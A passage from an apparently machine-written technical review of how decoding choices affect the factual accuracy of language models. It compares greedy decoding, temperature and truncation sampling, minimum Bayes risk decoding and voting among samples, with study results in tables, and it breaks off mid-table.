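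The proof also treats an answer as a single choice. In longer text, greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and can miss both the most probable reply and the most probable meaning, as in the example of Australia's capital. When a model reasons before answering, many chains of steps can lead to the same final answer. The answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those chains, but greedy decoding follows only one.

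### Base models writing freely

The largest factual gains from greedy decoding come from base models continuing a text. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave five base models true and false sentences to continue and checked the results against Wikipedia. One measure was the share of named entities, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant article. The other was the share of continuations that Wikipedia supported, according to a trained classifier. These are the results for true prompts:

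| Parameters | Entity errors, top-p 0.9 | Entity errors, greedy | Supported, top-p 0.9 | Supported, greedy | Repetition, top-p 0.9 | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
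| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding was more factual than top-p at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model made fewer entity errors with greedy decoding than a model 64 times larger made with top-p.

But greedy decoding also made the models repeat text. After a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model repeated an estimate of 228,000 new US cases until it reached the length limit. Given the false prompt that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, it generated the claim that eating too much red meat, sugar, fat and processed food can prevent it too. That claim is dangerously wrong, but the entity measure would barely register it because it names hardly any entities. The two measures correlated strongly with fact-checking by one expert, who was one of the researchers (0.81 for support and −0.77 for entity errors). The correlations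 were much weaker, at 0.47 and −0.46, when two crowd workers' judgements were included.

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. The opening "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but the next few words can make it so. They therefore designed a version of top-p, called factual-nucleus sampling, that becomes less random as each sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence it uses

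$$p_t = \max\left(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\right)$$

and it resets to $p$ after each full stop. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and a floor of $\omega = 0.3$, the cutoff is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.30 from the twelfth onwards. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model this gave 42.1% entity errors, which is about four-fifths of the improvement from top-p to greedy decoding. Repetition was 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding.

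Changing the training helped more. The largest model was trained further on Wikipedia, with each sentence labelled by topic and the loss computed only on the sentence's second half. Its entity error rate was then 18.3% even with ordinary top-p sampling, lower than the original model's rate with greedy decoding.

A newer method also varies the randomness, but according to the model's confidence. In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue against the common practice of exploring more when a model is unsure. One of their rules samples as usual but takes the most probable token whenever confidence falls below 0.3.

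For a calibrated model, always choosing the most probable token can improve accuracy more when the model is less certain. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and its only rival 0.05, choosing the top token is right 95% of the time, and sampling is right 90.5% of the time. If the top token has a probability of 0.28 and 72 others have 0.01 each, the figures are 28% and 8.6%. Li, Su and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematics and general reasoning, but they didn't set out to test factual recall.

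### Short answers and long solutions

Tuned models show much smaller differences on short answers. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples at a temperature of 1, without truncation, for GPT-4-Turbo and six open chat models. The next table averages the gaps over the seven models.

| Test | Task | Average lead of greedy decoding (points) | Range across models (points) |
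|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | Mostly short answers | 0.7 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice exams | 0.9 | −2.9 to 2.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.8 | 0.7 to 11.5 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 15.8 | 5.5 to 26.7 |

Song and colleagues attribute the small gaps on the first two tests to the tests' limited range of possible answers. Programs and calculations also have more steps that can go wrong. If a solution has 20 crucial steps and a random draw gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right 82% of the time.

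On the exam questions, it is uncertain even whether greedy decoding raises or lowers scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.7% with sampling and 47.8% with greedy decoding. For Qwen2-7B, the paper gives two different greedy scores, 64.4% and 61.0%, one above and one below the sampling average of 61.7%. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues, who found that greedy decoding scored lower than most sampling methods on factual precision.

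Greedy decoding can also reach a right answer through unsound reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a boy's ten karate classes cost \$60 in total, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost per class attended exceeds \$10. The answer is four, because six classes at \$10 make \$60. Song and colleagues present this problem as a success for greedy decoding, which answered correctly while 89% of 128 random draws were wrong. But the model was right by luck, because it had calculated a price of \$6 per class and subtracted that from ten.

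In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that temperature had almost no effect in a test of obscure facts. They wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model gets full credit for giving both accounts and partial credit for giving only one. It fails if it gives neither or adds a wrong answer.

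| Model | Both accounts, T = 0 | Both accounts, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

The failure rate is the closest of these measures to factual error. It was slightly lower at temperature zero for three of the four models, by at most 1.4 points. For comparison, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate of giving both accounts by 12.9 points. We would expect small differences because tuned models have narrow probability distributions. But Pan and colleagues held all other settings fixed, probably including truncation for the Qwen and Gemma models, so a temperature of 1 may not have meant sampling from the full distribution.

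### A test that sampling could not win

One study of factual questions appears to show a far larger effect. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) asked five tuned models questions from three standard collections, with answers of at most five tokens. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and drew ten answers at each temperature. Accuracy fell for every model, in some cases by more than 60%.

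However, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at a temperature of zero, 1,000 for each model and collection. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall. The test excluded questions where the top answer was wrong, on which sampling might have found the right one.

Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions, each with three possible answers to which it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It gets 50 right at a temperature of zero and 38 at a temperature of 1, so its accuracy falls by 12 percentage points. If we count only the 50 questions it got right at zero, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

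The design suits Fastowski and colleagues' own question of how stable a model's correct answers are. For each fact, they recorded a "breaking temperature", the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten sampled answers were right. Numbers and places tended to stay correct at higher temperatures, while people's names failed at the lowest. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because names take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to go wrong.

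The effect of temperature also depends on the number of alternative answers. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the other 0.1, the answer's probability stays above 0.5 at any temperature. If a hundred alternatives share that 0.1 equally, the answer's probability drops below 0.5 once the temperature exceeds about 1.5.

### Questions about long documents

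Roig's study of questions about documents is the largest test of temperature, with 172 billion tokens across 35 open models. It tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each. Zero gave the least fabrication in just under half of the 90 combinations, so Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the count, because the count compares zero with three higher temperatures combined. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first about 25% of the time, in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations. It came first in 42, nearly twice as many. The three higher temperatures shared the other 48, an average of 16 each. Unless one of them came first in at least 43, zero came first most often on fabrication, as it did on accuracy. The same model appears at several document lengths and on several machines, so the combinations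 aren't independent, but the count still doesn't support the original conclusion.

A count of wins also leaves out their size. On one type of hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time at a temperature of zero, and the rate rose gradually to 8.43% at higher temperatures. Differences between models were far larger. On the shortest documents, fabrication rates ranged from 1.19% to 78% across models, even with each model at its best temperature.

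The case against zero is stronger on loops. Greedy decoding has no way to escape a loop once it starts, whereas a random draw may break it. This table gives the share of replies that ran until the length limit cut them off:

| Model | Document length (tokens) | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
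| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

These are five of the ten models that Roig lists as most affected, and most models had almost no such failures on documents of 32,000 tokens. Roig counts every cut-off reply as a loop, though some may have been long but coherent. Still, the steady decline in cut-off replies as temperature rises is hard to explain unless most were loops. Readers can usually recognize a loop, so it does less harm than a plausible falsehood, but it leaves the question unanswered.

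Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. That seems reasonable for long documents if the model loops. Neither Roig's employer, Kamiwaza, nor Signal65, the firm that supplied the hardware, has an obvious stake in which temperature performs best.

### What goes wrong above 1

High temperatures cause a different failure. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and the other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48% at a temperature of 0.7, 38% at 1 and 10% at 1.3.

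The lost points came from replies that hit the length limit or never gave a readable answer. In the six fragile models, the share of such replies rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of replies that finished with a wrong answer stayed flat or fell. The failed replies typically began sensibly, then turned into strings of unrelated words.

A small calculation shows why this can happen so suddenly. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has 99.9% of the probability, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 increases their combined share to 5.6%. A reply of 400 tokens, about the length of a typical exam solution in these tests, then has almost no chance of containing no nonsense, compared with 67% at a temperature of 1. Real probabilities are spread less evenly, and the models differed widely. Hermes-3 lost only half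 as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model but different further training.

A high temperature can add believable errors as well as gibberish. At a temperature of 1.3, Hermes-3's finished answers were 47.7% accurate, compared with 64.0% for greedy decoding on the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B finished few answers, but those were as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions (78.9% for both).

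Truncation sampling is designed to remove those unlikely tokens. La Rosa tested top-p, top-k, min-p and a newer rule called top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose scores are within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score. Because temperature rescales all scores equally, top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature. The next table compares a fragile model with a robust one on MMLU-Pro.

| Decoding rule | Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
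|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% | 65.5% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Top-k 40 | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| Min-p 0.05 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% | 61.3% | 63.5% | 59.7% |
| Top-nσ 1.0 | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 61.0% |

Greedy decoding scored 54.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 64.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best truncation rule at a temperature of 1.3 recovered most of the loss but didn't beat greedy decoding.

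La Rosa compared truncation rules on six robust models, and none reliably improved on plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. Earlier claims that min-p and top-nσ help came from tests at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where models collapse without truncation. La Rosa also cites a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which min-p had no clear advantage when every rule was tuned over the same number of settings.

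The order in which temperature and top-p are applied can also matter. In the calculation above, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the sensible token's share to 94.4%, so top-p at 0.95 would then keep several thousand nonsensical tokens as well to reach 95%. If top-p were applied first, it would keep only the sensible token. On Llama-3.1-8B, truncating first raised top-p's score at a temperature of 1.3 from 16.0% to 37.5%. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1, the order made little difference for most models.

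Each test had only 50 questions, so small differences in these results mean little. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored higher than plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 for five of ten models, lower for four and the same for one. These results don't support a general rule about school mathematics, let alone about facts.

### What users can still set

Default temperatures are mostly below the range where models collapse. La Rosa found defaults of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for the popular program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Mistral suggests a much lower temperature, 0.15, for its instruction-tuned models.

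Some developers now advise against low temperatures. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping all Gemini 3 models at 1.0. It warns that lower settings may cause loops or worse performance, especially in complex mathematics and reasoning, but gives no measurements. Pan and colleagues also used 1.0 for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models, with truncation for all but GPT-OSS, following what they described as the makers' recommendations.

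The warning may not apply to simple factual recall. Pan and colleagues report using a temperature of zero for every model they reached through a programming interface, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, contrary to Google's advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave both accounts on 50.4% of the questions, the second-best result among 32 models, and failed on only 2.2%. If the interface applied the setting, a temperature of zero did no obvious harm on these questions, but Pan and colleagues didn't run Gemini at 1.0 for comparison.

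Several leading models accept only their default sampling settings, as Aboulalaâ reported, so their users can't choose greedy decoding. They can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

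## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and voting among samples

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding and majority voting sample several answers to the same question and compare them to produce a single reply. Both can add up the support for an answer across its different wordings, so they can recover a true answer that greedy decoding and beam search miss. This rarely changes the outcome on short factual questions. The gains are larger for long answers, where different samples contain different errors.

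### Choosing the most representative reply

MBR decoding starts from a similarity measure $u(h, y)$, which rates how good the reply $h$ would be if $y$ were the ideal one. It returns the reply with the highest expected similarity to everything the model might produce:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. Researchers first used the rule in statistical machine translation in the early 2000s, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*.

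Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so in practice a program draws $n$ replies and uses them both as the candidates and as stand-ins for the ideal reply:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(h, y_i)$$

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes $n$ generations instead of one, plus about $n^2$ comparisons, so 20 samples need about 400. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) drew 256 translations per sentence, which means about 65,536 comparisons for each sentence. That takes a lot of computation when the similarity measure is a neural network.

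To illustrate the rule, the table scores the five replies about Australia's capital with two measures. The first is 1 if two replies name the same city and 0 otherwise. The second is word overlap (F1), which is 2/3 for "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and 1/2 for "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney".

| Reply | Probability | Expected similarity, same city | Expected similarity, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
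| Sydney | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.317 |
| Canberra | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.370 |
| It's Melbourne | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.360 |
| It's Canberra | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.508 |
| It's Sydney | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.465 |

"Sydney" is the most probable text, but a wording of "Canberra" ranks above it under both measures. When the measure compares cities, the two wordings of "Canberra" tie for first, so either can be chosen. When it compares word overlap, "It's Canberra" ranks first, although it is only the fourth most probable reply. "It's Sydney", the least probable reply, ranks second because half of the model's replies begin with "It's".

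With a limited number of samples, the result depends partly on chance. If the program compares cities, Canberra wins about 66% of the time with 20 samples and about 87% with 100.

MBR also partly protects against the empty and copied texts that can be a model's most probable output. At LLaMA-7B's typical probability for an empty reply, about one in 450 sets of 20 samples would include one, and it would resemble none of the other samples. Müller and Sennrich (2021) found in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that MBR handled copied sentences in the training data and texts from unfamiliar subject areas better than beam search did, though it was still biased towards short translations.

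### Texts, results and meanings

Suppose the similarity measure is exact match, which gives 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum then vanishes except the one for $h$ itself:

$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[h = y] = P(h \mid x)$$

MBR now returns the most probable text, "Sydney". Searching for the mode is therefore MBR with a measure that gives no credit for paraphrases.

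Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that when minimum Bayes risk decoding compares samples by exact match, it picks the result that occurs most often. This kind of vote is little use on whole texts. The samples are often all different, as Eikema and Aziz found with translations, and the vote then ends in a tie.

Voting becomes useful once a program reduces each reply to its final answer. In self-consistency, a method introduced in 2022 for reasoning problems, the model writes several solutions and a program returns the most frequent final answer. If ten solutions all take different steps but six end in 42, the program returns 42. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025), Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues describe this as MBR with exact match on the extracted answers.

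Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before votes are counted. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and newer studies often have a language model group them. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that any member of the largest group can then serve as the reply.

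The groups also give a measure of uncertainty called semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues have used to detect hallucinations:

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

For the three cities, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, the entropy is 1.06 nats, the same as for about 2.9 equally likely answers. If one city had 90% and the others 5% each, the entropy would be the same as for about 1.5 equally likely answers. High entropy suggests that the model may be guessing.

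Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can look for the most probable result or meaning instead of the most probable text. With a graded measure of similarity, such as word overlap, it looks for something closer to the centre of the model's replies.

### Short factual questions

Tomov and colleagues compared decoding rules on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using four tuned models and 20 samples per question. The table gives the share of questions each rule got wrong.

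| Model | One sample | Greedy | Beam search | Most frequent answer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.8% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 42.4% | 41.6% | 41.5% | 41.4% |

Voting beat a single sample by 0.6 to 1.3 points, but beat greedy decoding by at most 0.2. Beam search did about as well as voting. Tomov and colleagues explain that on such simple questions the most probable meaning usually matches the most probable text. Voting among 20 replies would therefore add almost no accuracy for someone who can already use greedy decoding, but about a point for someone whose model accepts only its default sampling settings.

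A low count is still a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reported that the answers models gave more often were also more often right. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that the frequency of the top answer reliably matches its accuracy only in base models that answer directly.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families on three sets of questions, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. In the large majority of model and question-set combinations, answer frequency measured on separate samples had a lower calibration error than the confidence the models stated in words.

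The samples must be separate because counting the winner's votes in the same batch that selected it overstates how often the model gives that answer. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each. In a batch of ten, one of them will usually lead by chance, and the leader's average share is 62%. With 50 samples, it is still about 56%. If the answer is picked from one batch and counted in a second, its average share is 50%, which matches its true probability.

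Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that both estimates approach the true frequency as the number of samples grows. The two estimates differ most when the top two answers are nearly tied, so a large gap between the estimates is a sign of a hard question. But even a perfect estimate of frequency measures only how often the samples agree, and every sample can give the same false answer.

### Combining samples while writing a long answer

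Two long replies hardly ever match, so there is no final answer to count. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, combine samples as the model writes a new reply. The model first writes $k$ replies $r_1, \dots, r_k$ at a temperature of 0.7. A program then builds $k$ prompts, each containing the question, one of the replies and a request to answer the question again. The model processes all the prompts in parallel, and at each step the program adds the token with the highest total log-probability to every one of them:

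$$w_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(v \mid x, r_j, x, w_{<t})$$

A model tends to stay consistent with a reply in its prompt, so each prompt makes the claims in its reply more probable. Suppose three prompts ask for Harry Potter's birthday and give "July" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and "May" 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so "July" wins by 0.072 to 0.063. This works much like a majority vote, except that one prompt with very lopsided probabilities can outweigh the others. If the third prompt gave "July" 0.02 and "May" 0.9, "May" would win by 0.081 to 0.007.

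Cheng and colleagues compared this method with greedy decoding on six tuned models, using three tests: TruthfulQA, lists of five achievements of a computer scientist (Biographies), and document-length descriptions (LongFact). They used 16 samples for LongFact and, for the other two tests, the number of samples up to 16 that worked best. Each table cell gives the greedy result first.

| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | Biographies, correct claims | LongFact, precision | LongFact, recall at 128 |
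|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% | 75.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% | 70.7% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% | 61.1% → 68.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% | 57.1% → 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% | 58.3% → 69.7% |
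| GLM-4 9B | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% | 62.7% → 66.4% |

All 24 results improved. Precision and recall rose together on LongFact, so the method didn't become more accurate just by making fewer claims. The gains also held for larger models. On Biographies, Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gained 3.3 to 10.5 points.

Part of the improvement could come from giving the model a second attempt, since greedy decoding produces only one draft. But other methods that gave the model a second attempt were less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models to pick the most consistent of several samples, truthfulness on TruthfulQA changed by −4.4 to +3.4 points. The models tended to pick whichever sample came first in the prompt. When asked to reflect on the samples and write a new answer, their truthfulness changed by −3.9 to +4.9 points.

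The main cost is time. With only four samples, integrative decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

### Voting on single claims

*Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead applies voting to the individual claims in each sample. The model writes ten biographies of the same person and lists the claims in each. It scores each claim by the share of the other nine biographies that support it. It then returns either the biography whose claims have the highest average score or a new one written from the high-scoring claims.

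| Model | Method | Correct claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Average sample | 53.2% | 16.8 |
| | Select the best sample | 58.2% | 15.9 |
| | Write a new biography | 67.7% | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | Average sample | 63.1% | 20.0 |
| | Select the best sample | 66.5% | 19.4 |
| | Write a new biography | 73.1% | 18.3 |

The new biographies were shorter, but multiplying the two columns suggests they contained slightly more correct claims, about 10.1 instead of 8.9 for the smaller model and 13.4 instead of 12.6 for the larger one. The baseline is an average random sample at temperature 1, not greedy decoding, which might have scored higher. Claims with more support were more often true, especially with the larger model. The smaller one sometimes gave high scores to false claims.

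This method worked less well on longer answers. Cheng and colleagues repeated it on LongFact and found that writing a new answer from the best-supported claims lowered recall by 13 to 23 points compared with greedy decoding, while precision changed by between −2.9 and +1.8 points. Selecting the best sample instead raised precision by 0.1 to 2.5 points and lowered recall by only 0.2 to 2.7. With four samples, both versions took more than 70 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

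Voting on claims is also a form of MBR. Suppose a claim appears in a share $p$ of the samples, and treat $p$ as the probability that the claim belongs in the ideal answer. Leaving it out is then a mistake with probability $p$, and including it is a mistake with probability $1-p$. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best answer contains exactly the claims with $p \ge 1/2$, as Tomov and colleagues prove. If a false claim is $\lambda$ times as bad as an omission, the threshold rises to

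$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Someone who considers a false claim four times as bad as a missing one should therefore require support from 80% of the samples. This holds only to the extent that agreement between samples reflects truth.

### When the similarity measure misleads

MBR can select a false answer because of its wording. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and its only replies are "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "It's Sydney" with 0.31 and "It's Melbourne" with 0.29. "Canberra" is the most probable text and the most probable meaning. But if MBR measures similarity by word overlap, "It's Sydney" scores $0.31 + 0.5 \times 0.29 = 0.455$ because it shares a word with "It's Melbourne", while "Canberra" scores only 0.40.

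Many measures also give different results depending on which text they treat as ideal. For example, all the words of "Canberra" appear in "It's Canberra", but only half the words of "It's Canberra" appear in "Canberra". Sakai and colleagues tested several ways of combining both directions in translation and found that the effects depended mainly on the similarity measure and were broadly consistent across languages and datasets. They scored the translations with automatic quality measures and did not check for false statements.

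A different problem arises when the samples include several kinds of reply. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps disconnecting. The prompt tells the model to write either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR picks a reply that mixes a few steps with a line for an email, because it resembles all the other samples a little. That reply breaks the instruction and does neither job well.

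Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies that differed in purpose, emotion or format, and checked how often MBR's choice was also the most representative reply among those of its own kind. It was in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another.

They tried three fixes. The first treats any similarity below a threshold as zero, so very different replies no longer influence the choice. In the Canberra example, with a threshold of 0.6, replies would no longer count as similar just for sharing "It's", and "Canberra" would win. The second sorts the replies into clusters and applies MBR only within the largest. The third gives less weight to comparisons between replies of different kinds.

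With 30 samples from a 13-billion-parameter model, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0% on single-turn questions from MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. On multi-turn conversations, it lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 70.0%, while the other two repairs raised it by 1 to 3 points. A language model judged the responses on overall quality, so these win rates are weak evidence about truthfulness.

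Tomov and colleagues convert each reply into the information that matters for the task, such as a set of answers, instead of comparing texts. They then build the best result from the parts, even if no sample contained it. On questions with several correct answers, this reduced the average number of missing or wrong answers by 16% to 21% compared with greedy decoding, though F1 improved by only 0.8 to 2.0 points. The method can also return nothing, in which case the model in effect abstains. This happens if three replies to "Which ocean borders the USA?" name three different oceans, because none reaches half the votes.

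For summaries, they extracted relations such as "Paris is the capital of France", kept those that appeared in at least half of the samples and rebuilt a summary from them. The rebuilt summaries scored 4.4 to 5.9 points higher than greedy decoding on AlignScore, which measures faithfulness to a source. But agreement with the relations in the reference summaries fell for two of the four models.

Drawing samples from several models might help if their errors differ. Daheim and colleagues combined four versions of a small Gemma model to summarise news articles. On FactCC, an automatic check of whether a source supports a summary, one of their four combinations scored 32.9, against 27.5 for MBR with one conventionally trained model. The other three scored between 26.1 and 27.5. They also found that translation quality was higher on sentences where the samples resembled each other, so expected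 similarity can help decide when to abstain. With a single model, this worked for random samples but failed for candidates from beam search.

### What the theory guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a limit on how far MBR can fall short. They define the ideal reply as the one with the highest expected similarity to what people would write. The shortfall is the difference between its expected similarity and that of the reply MBR picks. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

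$$\text{shortfall} \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \log d} + 2W$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples, and $d$ is the length of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each text. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the model's replies and that of people's replies, which measures how much the probabilities would have to move to turn one into the other.

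The first two terms shrink as $n$ grows. For large $n$ the first is much larger than the second, so halving their sum takes about four times as many samples. The last term doesn't shrink, because drawing more samples from a model doesn't change how it differs from people.

The proof assumes that the similarity of two texts is the inner product of their embeddings, and that the samples serve as both candidates and references. Several leading translation measures, including COMET, don't satisfy the assumption about embeddings.

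The bound is also loose at practical sample sizes. Similarity lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 768 numbers per text, a common size, and $\delta = 0.05$, the first two terms alone stay above 1 until $n$ reaches about 2,850. The theorem therefore can't explain why 10 or 20 samples often work well.

Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar bound for choosing the most probable text and find that the MBR bound shrinks faster in several cases. This doesn't prove that MBR is better, because the two bounds measure different kinds of shortfall and neither is known to be tight. For truthfulness, it matters more that both bounds use what people would write as the standard. If most people would repeat a misconception, output that meets this standard perfectly could repeat it too.

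Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues prove a different guarantee for a version of MBR that also uses a reward model. In the simplest case, each sample's vote has a weight proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ controls how much rewards matter. Suppose six of ten samples give a wrong answer with reward 0.2 and four give the right one with reward 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the right answer wins 10.9 to 9.0 despite having fewer votes.

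As the number of samples grows, the weighted scores approach those that MBR would compute from $\pi^*$, the optimal preference-tuned model. If the reward model gave wrong answers no weight, the method would always choose a right one with enough samples. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues tested it on mathematics and programming, where a reward model can check the steps of a solution. If a reward model scores a popular falsehood above the truth, more samples could make the method more likely to choose the falsehood.

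## When the most probable answer is false

Voting picks the answer a model gives most often, whether or not it is true. When a false answer is the most frequent, drawing more samples makes the vote less accurate. How often this happens depends largely on whether the model's errors are concentrated on one answer or scattered over many.

### The same accuracy, opposite results

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, and each sample gives the true one with probability $p$. A majority vote among 15 independent samples is right when at least eight of them are right:

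$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{j=8}^{15} \binom{15}{j} p^j (1-p)^{15-j}$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is about 79%, and at $p = 0.4$ about 21%. The next table adds a third case, in which the true answer again has a 40% probability but the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers.

| Decoding rule | Truth 60%, one wrong answer | Truth 40%, one wrong answer | Truth 40%, six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
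| One random draw | 60% | 40% | 40% |
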